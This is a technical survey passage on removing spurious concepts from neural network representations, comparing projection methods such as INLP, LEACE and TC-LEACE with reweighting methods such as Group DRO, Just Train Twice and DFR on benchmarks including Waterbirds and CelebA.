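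For a concept with two values, each round of INLP removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the vectors of 7,500 male-leaning and 7,500 female-leaning words. A linear probe classified the words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0% afterward. The researchers had aimed only to block linear probes, which may be enough when the classifier's head is also linear.

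They also noticed that a probe may be unable to detect a concept across a whole dataset but still detect it within one class. For example, a probe might fail to predict gender across all occupations but still predict it among nurses. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen task class. This variant needs task labels as well as concept labels.

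### LEACE and its guarantee

INLP needs many rounds because a probe's direction usually isn't the one along which the groups' averages differ. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that projecting out the difference between the averages once hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

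Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that one projection can be enough. A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If every group has the same average vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. If the averages differ, some linear probe can beat the constant guess.

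Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions ("whitening"). It then finds the component that is correlated with the concept, converts this component back to the original scale and subtracts it:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x])$$

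Here $W$ is the whitening matrix, $W^{+}$ reverses it, and $P$ projects onto the whitened covariance between the vectors and the concept. The formula needs no repeated training.

The 1,000 bird photographs and the two-number encoder from the first section show what the guarantee covers. Bird and background ($+1$ for waterbirds and for water) agree in 95% of the photographs, so the covariance of the vector with the background is $(0.9, 1)$. LEACE deletes this direction, and only one informative number remains:

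$$\text{bird}-0.9\times\text{background}$$

A waterbird gets 0.1 on water and 1.9 on land. A landbird gets −0.1 on land and −1.9 on water. The average over the 500 water photographs is $(475\times0.1-25\times1.9)/500=0$, and the land average is also 0. Logistic regression trained to predict the background from these values would therefore give them zero weight.

A nonlinear probe could still recover the background perfectly, since each of the four groups has its own value. A linear probe could also recover it among waterbirds alone. The bird classes are still separable in this noise-free example, but the 950 ordinary photographs now lie so close to the boundary between the classes that a little noise would cause errors.

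The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the projection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four frozen image encoders and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. It measured attackers by AUROC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

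### Why a probe picks up task features

Both projection and adversarial training rely on a classifier that is supposed to find the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that such a classifier can also pick up task features, even in conditions that should make the concept easy to find. They assume that the encoder is frozen, that both labels have two values and that three further conditions hold:

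- The representation has separate coordinates for the task and the concept.
- A linear boundary that uses only the concept coordinates separates the two concept values perfectly.
- Among the training examples closest to that boundary, the task coordinates also separate the two concept values.

The third condition is their formal version of a spurious correlation. They also assume that training maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. On separable data, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution if trained long enough. Under these assumptions, they prove in a lemma that the probe gives the task features some weight, even though it would be 100% accurate without them.

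A probe trained to predict a concept can also rely on the task feature. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the task, the sign of the second gives the concept, and the training vectors are $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(-1,2.5)$ and $(1,-2.5)$. A probe with direction $(0,1)$ uses only the concept coordinate and classifies all four correctly, but the first two vectors are only 1 away from its boundary. A probe with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ uses both coordinates and also classifies all four correctly, with every vector 1.4 away. No other direction has a larger margin for these vectors, so training that maximizes the margin produces the second probe.

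INLP then projects along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Consider two new inputs of the same task class:

- For $(1,2)$, the component along the probe is $0.6+1.6=2.2$. Subtracting $2.2\times(0.6,0.8)$ leaves $(-0.32, 0.24)$.
- For $(1,-1)$, the component is $0.6-0.8=-0.2$. Subtracting $-0.2\times(0.6,0.8)$ leaves $(1.12,-0.84)$.

Before the projection, a head that uses only the task coordinate put both inputs in the positive class. Now it puts them in different classes, only because their concept values differ. The projection has made a classifier that ignored the concept depend on it. Retraining the head would not solve this, because the projection reduces each input to the single number $0.8\times\text{task}-0.6\times\text{concept}$. A second round of projection in a different direction would delete that number too.

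The theorem about projection generalises this example. If the probe uses both concept and task features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot separate them again. If the probe uses only task features, the projection damages the task and leaves the concept intact. Each further projection along a new direction shrinks the vectors, and enough projections can reduce them to zero.

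In their analysis of adversarial training, Kumar, Tan and Sharma add a trainable linear layer after the frozen encoder. They prove that some layer keeps part of the concept but has a larger task margin than an ideal layer, while the adversary is no more accurate than it would be with the ideal layer. With further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundaries, this layer also has a lower total training loss, so training favours it over the ideal one. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, a newly trained attacker detected concept information that the adversary had missed. A newly trained linear attacker would not reveal the problem here, because it would be no more accurate than with the ideal layer.

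### Tests on classifiers that ignore the concept

The proofs depend on a frozen encoder and tidy coordinates, so Kumar, Tan and Sharma also ran experiments without these assumptions. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | does the sentence contain a number word? | sentence length |
| MultiNLI | does the second sentence contradict the first? | negation words |
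| Twitter-PAN16 | did the tweet mention another user? | author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | is the tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | author's race |

The tweet experiments follow Elazar and Goldberg's but cover only gender and race, not age. For each dataset, the researchers varied $\kappa$, the share of examples whose task and concept labels agree. A value of 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means complete correlation.

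One test starts with a "clean" classifier, trained on examples that all have the same concept value, so the concept could not help it predict the label. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. INLP, applied with the head frozen, eventually reduced its accuracy on the synthetic task to chance (50%) at every value of $\kappa$, and did so sooner when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every $\kappa$ above 0.5, and on both Twitter datasets it fell below 60%.

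Stopping early is the usual way to avoid this collapse, but it can leave a classifier that depends more on the concept than it did before INLP. The researchers measured this directly on the synthetic data by changing a sentence's length and observing the prediction. At $\kappa=0.8$, task accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

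For real text, where nobody can simply switch an author's gender, they proposed a spuriousness score. It compares accuracy on the minority groups, where task and concept labels disagree, with the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same groups:

$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on minority groups}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on them}}\right|$$

If the clean classifier gets 90% and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.33. On the synthetic data, the score correlated with the direct measurement at 0.83. But a classifier that guesses at random gets 50% on the minority groups and so scores 0.44, although it does not use the concept. A high score can therefore mean either that the classifier relies on the shortcut or that it does the task poorly.

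Compared with standard training, adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and it made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets. On the synthetic data, the score was zero after standard training but nonzero after adversarial training. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy after adversarial training stopped falling at about $\kappa$, the accuracy that task features alone would give, so the probe could not show whether removal had worked.

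INLP as originally proposed retrains the head, which could repair some of the damage. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) trained a new linear head after removal. They tested INLP, LEACE and a related projection method, RLACE, on Waterbirds and CelebA, with target data in which label and shortcut were uncorrelated. All three methods lost accuracy as the correlation between label and shortcut in the source data grew. The methods did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. The bird example for LEACE suggests that this happens because the common groups end up closest to the boundary.

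The same paper proposes joint subspace estimation (JSE), which fits a task direction and a concept direction together and keeps them at right angles. It deletes a direction only if that direction predicts the concept better than it predicts the task. JSE lost less accuracy than the other methods on both image datasets, especially under strong correlation. In a repeat of the clean-classifier test with BERT and MultiNLI, it was the only method that did no harm. In the ordinary MultiNLI test it did no better than LEACE or RLACE, perhaps because the two concepts overlap in BERT's representation and the right-angle assumption fails.

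### Erasing the concept while keeping the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLINCE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Like LEACE, it makes the covariance between the vectors and the concept zero, which prevents linear probes from recovering the concept. It also leaves the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged.

In the bird example, LEACE lowers the average bird coordinate of the 500 waterbirds from 1 to 0.19. SPLINCE restores it to 1 by multiplying the remaining number by about 5.3. This can help a head trained before the projection and kept frozen. But SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction, so each one's output is a linear function of the other's. As He and colleagues point out, a linear head retrained to its optimum without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after either method. In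 their tests on chest X-rays, retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 AUROC between the two methods.

The stretching also has a cost. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a lower limit for any linear map that deletes one direction and preserves another. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the map must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

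In the bird example, the covariance directions for bird and background are so close that this factor is about 9.5, and noise along the stretched direction grows with it. If the two directions coincide, no such map exists. They coincide in the example when the correlation is complete. SPLINCE then has no solution, and LEACE turns every source photograph into the same vector.

He and colleagues proved a more basic conflict. The covariance between the vectors and the concept has two parts. One comes from differences within each task class, such as waterbirds on water compared with waterbirds on land. The other comes from differences between the classes in their average vectors and in how often the concept occurs. To make the total zero while the classes still differ, a method has to leave a within-class part that cancels the between-class part. So if task and concept are correlated, no method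 can prevent linear probes from detecting the concept both over the whole dataset and within each class while keeping a linear task signal. This applies to both SPLINCE and LEACE.

They chose to block probes within each class. Their variant, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes only the within-class covariance, which follows the same idea as Ravfogel and colleagues' single-class probes but needs no repeated training. These are the values of the bird coordinate after each method:

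| Group | Photographs | Before | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 1 | 1.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.53 | −1 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | −1 | −1.9 | −10 | −1 |

A probe can still predict the background from TC-LEACE's output with 95% accuracy, but only from information about the bird. This is the better result for a classifier meant to recognise birds. However, the method depends on the 50 mismatched photographs. It does nothing when bird and background are completely correlated, and the same is true of the within-label removal that Parikh and colleagues tested.

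Stronger, nonlinear erasure does not avoid the conflict. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) presents a method that also resists nonlinear probes, and measures how much task information it loses as it erases more of the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that in a synthetic test, a nonlinear probe stayed near chance after erasure. Information independent of the concept survived, but a coordinate tied to the concept became harder to recover as the tie grew stronger. He and colleagues also prove that if a useful representation is fully independent of a correlated concept, it must still reveal that concept within at least one task class.

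### Removal from frozen image encoders

He and colleagues tested their account on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the concept was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Tubes are a known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers, and 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a pneumothorax. The encoder was RAD-DINO, which other researchers had trained on chest X-rays. All figures in the table are AUROCs on new patients.

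| What the classifier predicts | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042 and gave about the same protection against the best attacker. After LEACE, treated cases, which are the common combination, were harder to detect than untreated ones, as in the bird example. The neural network's score fell little with either method because LEACE had made most of the task information inaccessible to linear classifiers without deleting it. On the CelebA pairs, where most correlations were weak, TC-LEACE's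 advantage was not statistically significant overall and appeared mainly for the most strongly correlated pairs.

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested whether the background in Waterbirds images is easy to remove from a representation when its exact location in each image is known. They used masks of the birds to measure how strongly each coordinate of a frozen ResNet-50 encoder responded to bird and background pixels. A linear head on all 2,048 coordinates had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 coordinates most focused on the bird raised this to 67.7%. The same selection did not help with DINOv2, a newer encoder whose individual coordinates mix bird and background more evenly.

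They then trained a linear map that split the ResNet-50 vector into a bird part, a background part and a remainder. A head trained on the bird part reached 78.7% accuracy in the worst group, and 81.7% when the researchers kept only that part's 20 main directions of variation. Heads trained on data with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, which they treat as an upper bound. So a linear map could separate most of the mixed information. But they fitted the map to training data in which they had repeated the rare groups until all four groups were equally common. This rebalancing can help even when nothing is removed from the representation, so it may account for some of the gain.

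In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) study a concept that people cannot see, the traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in images. Image encoders pick up these traces, apparently because some subjects are more often photographed or processed in particular ways. To test this explanation, the researchers recompressed ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, linking compression settings to the image classes with varying strength. Networks trained on versions with stronger links encoded the settings more clearly and did worse on the original test images. They were also better at detecting resizing and some camera properties, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

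To remove the traces, Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to each of several frozen encoders and trained it against a linear adversary that predicted the compression settings. They trained the layer to make the adversary's predictions uncertain, keep each vector close to the original, and move apart the vectors of images with the same settings. Afterwards, newly trained linear probes were worse at predicting the settings, and accuracy on ImageNet classes stayed the same or rose slightly. On three altered versions of ImageNet, including one made of sketches, the layer improved the results of many encoders but sometimes worsened those of encoders that had been less sensitive to the traces, such as DINOv2.

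Adversarial removal worked better here than in the text experiments. One likely reason is that the researchers could recompress any image themselves, so the settings did not have to be correlated with what the image showed. The adversary then gains little from using task features. But the probes were linear, and a nonlinear probe might still detect the traces.

### Why perfect removal can lower accuracy

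In the failures described so far, the removal method damages the task features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that accuracy can fall even if removal is perfect and the intended features fully determine the answer. This happens because training data usually leave some directions of variation unseen, and a shortcut changes what the model assumes about them.

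They analyse linear regression with more features than training examples. Many models then fit the data perfectly, and they assume that training picks the one with the smallest squared weights. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog gives an example with three intended features, where the correct answer and the shortcut are

$$y=2z_1+2z_2+2z_3,\qquad s=z_1+2z_2-2z_3$$

The only training example has $z=(1,0,0)$, so $y=2$ and $s=1$. Without the shortcut, the smallest model that fits is $2z_1$, with a squared weight of 4. With the shortcut, $z_1+s$ also fits, and its squared weights add up to 2. Substituting the formula for $s$ turns this model into $2z_1+2z_2-2z_3$. It has the correct weight for $z_2$, which never varied in training, and the wrong sign for $z_3$.

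| New input | Correct answer | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,0)$ | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| $(1,0,1)$ | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the shortcut therefore hurts on inputs where $z_2$ varies and helps where $z_3$ varies. (The post reverses the two effects, but the arithmetic gives this result.) In general, removal hurts if the shortcut relates to the answer in much the same way in the unseen directions as in the seen ones.

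Khani and Liang also tested a small neural network on CelebA. The network predicted whether a celebrity wore lipstick, and the shortcut was whether they wore earrings. They supplied the earrings label as a separate input, so they could remove it exactly, although the earrings were still visible in the photograph. Removing the label lowered average accuracy by about one point from 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both or neither, but rose for people who wore only one, the groups that the shortcut had misled. People with earrings but no lipstick had the lowest accuracy before removal, at 33%, and improved substantially.

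The theory also shows that removing a shortcut can increase the error on some target data, even when the shortcut and the label are independent in the training data. With two shortcuts, removing one makes the linear model more sensitive to the other. With camera traces, however, Stojnić and colleagues found that removing compression information also reduced sensitivity to other traces, perhaps because all of them depend on similar fine detail in the pixels. As a remedy, Khani and Liang propose robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data to train a model to match the predictions of the model with the shortcut without relying on the shortcut itself.

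## Reweighting or retraining on the rare groups

Other methods leave the shortcut in the representation and change how much each training example counts. In the Waterbirds training data, 240 of the 4,795 photographs show a bird on the unusual background (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). A classifier that uses only the background gets all 240 wrong, so giving them more weight increases the training loss from relying on the background.

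Three well-known studies use this idea. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) developed a new algorithm for an existing method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), and tested it on large neural networks. The algorithm raises the weight of groups with a high loss. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train one network, then train a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) keep the encoder from standard training and refit only the last layer on balanced groups, which they call deep feature reweighting (DFR). The table gives the original Waterbirds results, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

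| Method | Standard training | With the method | Group labels for training | Group labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 97.0%, 63.7% | 93.5%, 91.4% | all training images | validation images |
| Just Train Twice | 97.3%, 72.6% | 93.3%, 86.7% | none | validation images |
| DFR | 98.1%, 74.9% | 94.2%, 92.9% | validation images, for the head only | validation images |

All three studies used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but their worst-group results for standard training differ by 11 points, so the gains over standard training are not comparable. Each method lost about four points of average accuracy.

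### Group DRO

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ for the number of examples in group $g$. An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Theirs gives each group a weight $q_g$ and changes the weights gradually. One step goes as follows:

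1. Choose a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network with the example's gradient, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose all four groups have a weight of 0.25, $\eta$ is 0.01, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0. That group's weight becomes $0.25\times e^{0.02}=0.2551$, and the four weights add up to 1.0051. After rescaling, waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.2538 and each other group has 0.2487.

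The change is small, but it compounds. If the algorithm drew every group 100 times and the losses stayed at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the others, the weight of waterbirds on land would reach 0.69. In practice, the network improves on that group as the group's weight grows. Once the group's loss is no higher than the others', its weight stops growing relative to theirs.

A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance by sampling every group equally often. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, but only 64.8% on MultiNLI, where standard training reached 66.4% and Group DRO 77.7%. Groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and on MultiNLI the equal weights seem to have overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, some fixed weights give the Group DRO solution. But finding those weights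 is as hard as solving the original problem, and they may not exist for a neural network.

Group DRO also needs something to stop the network from memorising the training data. A network that classifies every training image correctly has almost no loss in any group, so Group DRO has little left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy with Group DRO was only 76.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA it was 41.1%, the same as with standard training. A strong penalty on large weights raised the Waterbirds figure to 84.6%, and stopping after one pass through the data raised it to 86.0%.

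Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, to give small groups more weight in training. With $C=2$, the value that worked best on the validation set, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

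The method requires someone to know the shortcut and label it in every training image, though the labels can be imprecise. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training.

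### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling the shortcut in the training data. A network that relies on the background will misclassify mainly birds on unusual backgrounds, so its mistakes can stand in for group labels. They train a first network for a limited number of passes, $T$, and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$. They then train a second network on

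$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

On Waterbirds the best settings were $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$.

The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They made up 19.1% of the set, so it had roughly 255 photographs in total. With each photograph counted 100 times, the error set makes up about 85% of the examples in the second round of training.

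About half of the set was waterbirds on water, which fit the correlation. The first network probably missed them because fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds. Removing them from the set nevertheless lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. The mix of groups mattered more than the particular photographs, since replacing every photograph in the set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%.

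Training of the first network has to stop at the right time. If it trains for too long, it memorises the rare examples and they drop out of the error set. If it trains too briefly, many of its mistakes have nothing to do with the background. On Waterbirds, the method worked best with 40 to 60 passes.

Choosing $T$ and the other settings requires group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on the test set fell to 62.5%, ten points below that of standard training tuned for the worst group. Few labels were enough, though, as the method reached 86.9% with 119 group-labelled validation images and 76.0% with half as many.

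Keeping the error set fixed also mattered. In a variant that updated the set during the second round of training, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes and 77.1% with one every 10. Liu and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Deep feature reweighting

Group DRO and Just Train Twice both train the whole network on reweighted examples. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this may be unnecessary. They trained networks on Waterbirds in the standard way, then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the original test images to 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the standard networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as if there had been no shortcut.

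A network's score for a photograph was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When the bird and background pointed to different labels, the background could contribute more to the score, which may be why the networks failed on ordinary images.

DFR corrects this by changing only the head:

1. Train the network in the standard way and discard its head.
2. Run held-out images with group labels through the encoder. Keep all the vectors from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
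3. Fit a new linear head to these vectors by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
4. Repeat this with ten random selections and average the heads.

The two-number encoder from the first section maps a waterbird on land to $(1,-1)$. Suppose standard training produces a head with weights $(0.5, 1)$. The bird then scores $0.5-1=-0.5$, and the classifier labels it a landbird. In balanced groups, the background carries no information about the label, so logistic regression gives it a weight of zero and the new head uses only the bird.

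The penalty matters because the Waterbirds head has 2,048 inputs and only about 500 images to learn from. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. The new head also does better when it is fitted on images that the encoder was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted it on balanced training images, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% when they used held-out images. They attribute the difference to the encoder producing different vectors for rare examples it has trained on than for new ones.

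DFR's success implies that the encoder had learned the intended feature and that the head had given it too little weight. The network could not have learned about birds from the balanced images alone, since training all of its layers from scratch on those images gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%.

However, many of the encoder's bird features may have come from ImageNet pretraining. With an encoder trained only on ImageNet, a refitted head reached 88.7%. Without pretraining, standard training on Waterbirds reached 6.9% in the worst group and DFR reached 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining. The encoder needs enough data, whether from pretraining or the target dataset, to learn the intended feature.

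Kirichenko and colleagues also tested stacked images, which Shah and colleagues had used to show that networks ignore the more complex feature. The upper half was a simple digit, and the lower half was another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the upper half predicted the training labels perfectly, the networks scored 0% in the worst group, but a refitted head still classified the lower digit with 99% accuracy. For vehicles, the refitted head's accuracy was about the same as the 61.4% reached by a head on an encoder trained only on the upper digits, so there was no clear sign that the encoder trained on the stacked images had learned anything about vehicles. When the upper half agreed with the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, a refitted head classified all three kinds of lower half almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

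### Choosing examples by disagreement

DFR still needs group labels for the images used to refit the head. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, first tried balancing only the classes. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so balancing its classes also balances its groups, and worst-group accuracy was 92.6%, about the same as with DFR. The CelebA validation set is as skewed as its training set, and worst-group accuracy there was 73.7%, compared with 87.0% for DFR.

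Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) looks for the rare examples by comparing two versions of the network, one from early in training and one from the end. It picks the unlabelled held-out images on which their predicted probabilities differ most. People label these images, and SELF then finetunes the existing last layer on them with balanced classes. It needs labels for fewer than 3% of the held-out images, and in some cases for only 20. Its developers still used group labels to choose settings such as the number of images.

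They compared this with other ways of choosing the examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and its shortcut is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Examples used to adjust the head | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out examples, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
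| A random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Examples the final network gets wrong | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Examples on which the two networks disagree (SELF) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On Waterbirds, SELF beat random selection by only 1.9 points, about as much as random selection's results varied between runs. The validation set there is balanced, so selecting examples more carefully adds little. SELF's advantage was larger on CelebA and MultiNLI, but random selection did slightly better on CivilComments.

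Disagreement is a useful signal when the two networks rely on the shortcut to different degrees, because their predictions then differ most where the shortcut and the intended feature point to different labels. It does not matter which network relies on the shortcut more. Just Train Twice assumes that the early network does, but on CivilComments worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, which may explain why selection by errors did so badly there. Misclassified examples can also be mislabelled or unusually hard. SELF should fail if both networks rely on the shortcut equally, since they would then make the same mistakes.

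LaBonte and colleagues also trained a network on 95% of the data, then refitted its head on the other 5%, balancing the classes but not the groups. Both parts had the same group imbalance, and the method used no group labels, even for tuning. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than after class-balanced training on all the data, a gain the researchers could not explain. On MultiNLI it was lower, perhaps because holding out 5% of the data hurt the initial training.

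### Clusters and captions

GEORGE, a 2020 method by Sohoni and colleagues, infers groups by clustering the encoder's vectors, then uses the clusters as approximate group labels for Group DRO. If waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land form separate clusters, this recovers the groups without anyone having to identify the background as the relevant feature. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, GEORGE relies on the subclasses being separable. If the vectors of waterbirds differ more by species or pose than by background, the clusters will reflect those differences and the reweighting will miss the shortcut.

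Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, cluster images by the attributes that the classifier seems to rely on. A pretrained vision-language model, which describes images in words, writes a caption for every training image. The nouns and adjectives in the captions become candidate attributes, such as "water" or "tree branch". For each attribute and class, the method computes a score:

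$$\gamma=\tanh\left|\log\frac{\text{accuracy on the class with the attribute}}{\text{accuracy on the class without it}}\right|$$

If a classifier is right about 96.3% of waterbirds on water and 72.6% of those on land, "water" gets a score of 0.28 for waterbirds. A score of zero means the attribute makes no difference to accuracy. Each image has a list of scores for the attributes in its caption, and the method clusters images with similar lists. It then splits each class label by cluster, so "waterbird" might become "waterbird, water cluster" and "waterbird, land cluster". The network learns to predict these finer labels from data in which the clusters are balanced. The method repeats these steps because reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

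Zheng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on five datasets, without using group labels. The method can find only shortcuts that appear in captions, so it misses traces left by a camera or by image compression. Its score also uses accuracy on the training data. If a network has memorised the rare examples, it classifies nearly all the training waterbirds correctly on either background, so "water" scores close to zero however much the network relies on it for new images.

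### Consensus among several encoders

A background that is hard to separate from other features in one encoder's vectors may stand out in another's. Li and colleagues built their method, CHORD, on this idea. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. Pass the labelled images through the network that needs correcting and through several other pretrained encoders. For each encoder, compute the average vector of the waterbirds and that of the landbirds.
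2. Mark a bird as an outlier if its vector is closer to the other class's average than to its own. A waterbird on land is likely to be one.
3. Return to the network that needs correcting. For each encoder's set of outliers, learn a scaling of the network's coordinates that brings the outliers and the other birds of the same class closer together. This shrinks coordinates in which the two differ, such as those that encode the background.
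4. Keep an outlier if it was also one in the original network and if the scaling moves it back to its own class.
5. Refit the head on scaled vectors, taking half of each batch from the birds that were kept and half from ordinary ones. Birds that more encoders picked out tend to appear more often.

The other encoders only help select examples and are not part of the final classifier. CHORD reached 95.5% accuracy on average and 93.1% in the worst group, compared with 97.3% and 72.6% for standard training, and used no group labels for training or tuning. However, it refit the head on the Waterbirds validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, and LaBonte and colleagues got 91.1% using a random selection from that set.

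CelebA is therefore a better test of the search for rare examples. Worst-group accuracy there was 84.3% when the outliers came only from the corrected network's own vectors, and 89.1% when they came from all the encoders. It fell to 75.3% when Li and colleagues replaced the outliers from the six other encoders with random sets of the same size, so those encoders supplied useful information. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 71.4%, close to the 74.5% that Group DRO reached with group labels.

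Like DFR, CHORD requires the frozen encoder to contain the intended feature. It also ignores any rare example that is not an outlier in the network it corrects, even if the example is an outlier in every other encoder.

### When no example breaks the correlation

If the 240 mismatched photographs are missing from Waterbirds, two of the four groups are empty and Group DRO has no loss to compute for them. Just Train Twice can no longer use the first network's mistakes to find images with unusual backgrounds, because there are none. SELF's two networks can both classify every image by its background. Zheng and colleagues' method gives a score of zero, by definition, to any attribute that appears in every image of a class, since the attribute could be part of what defines the class.

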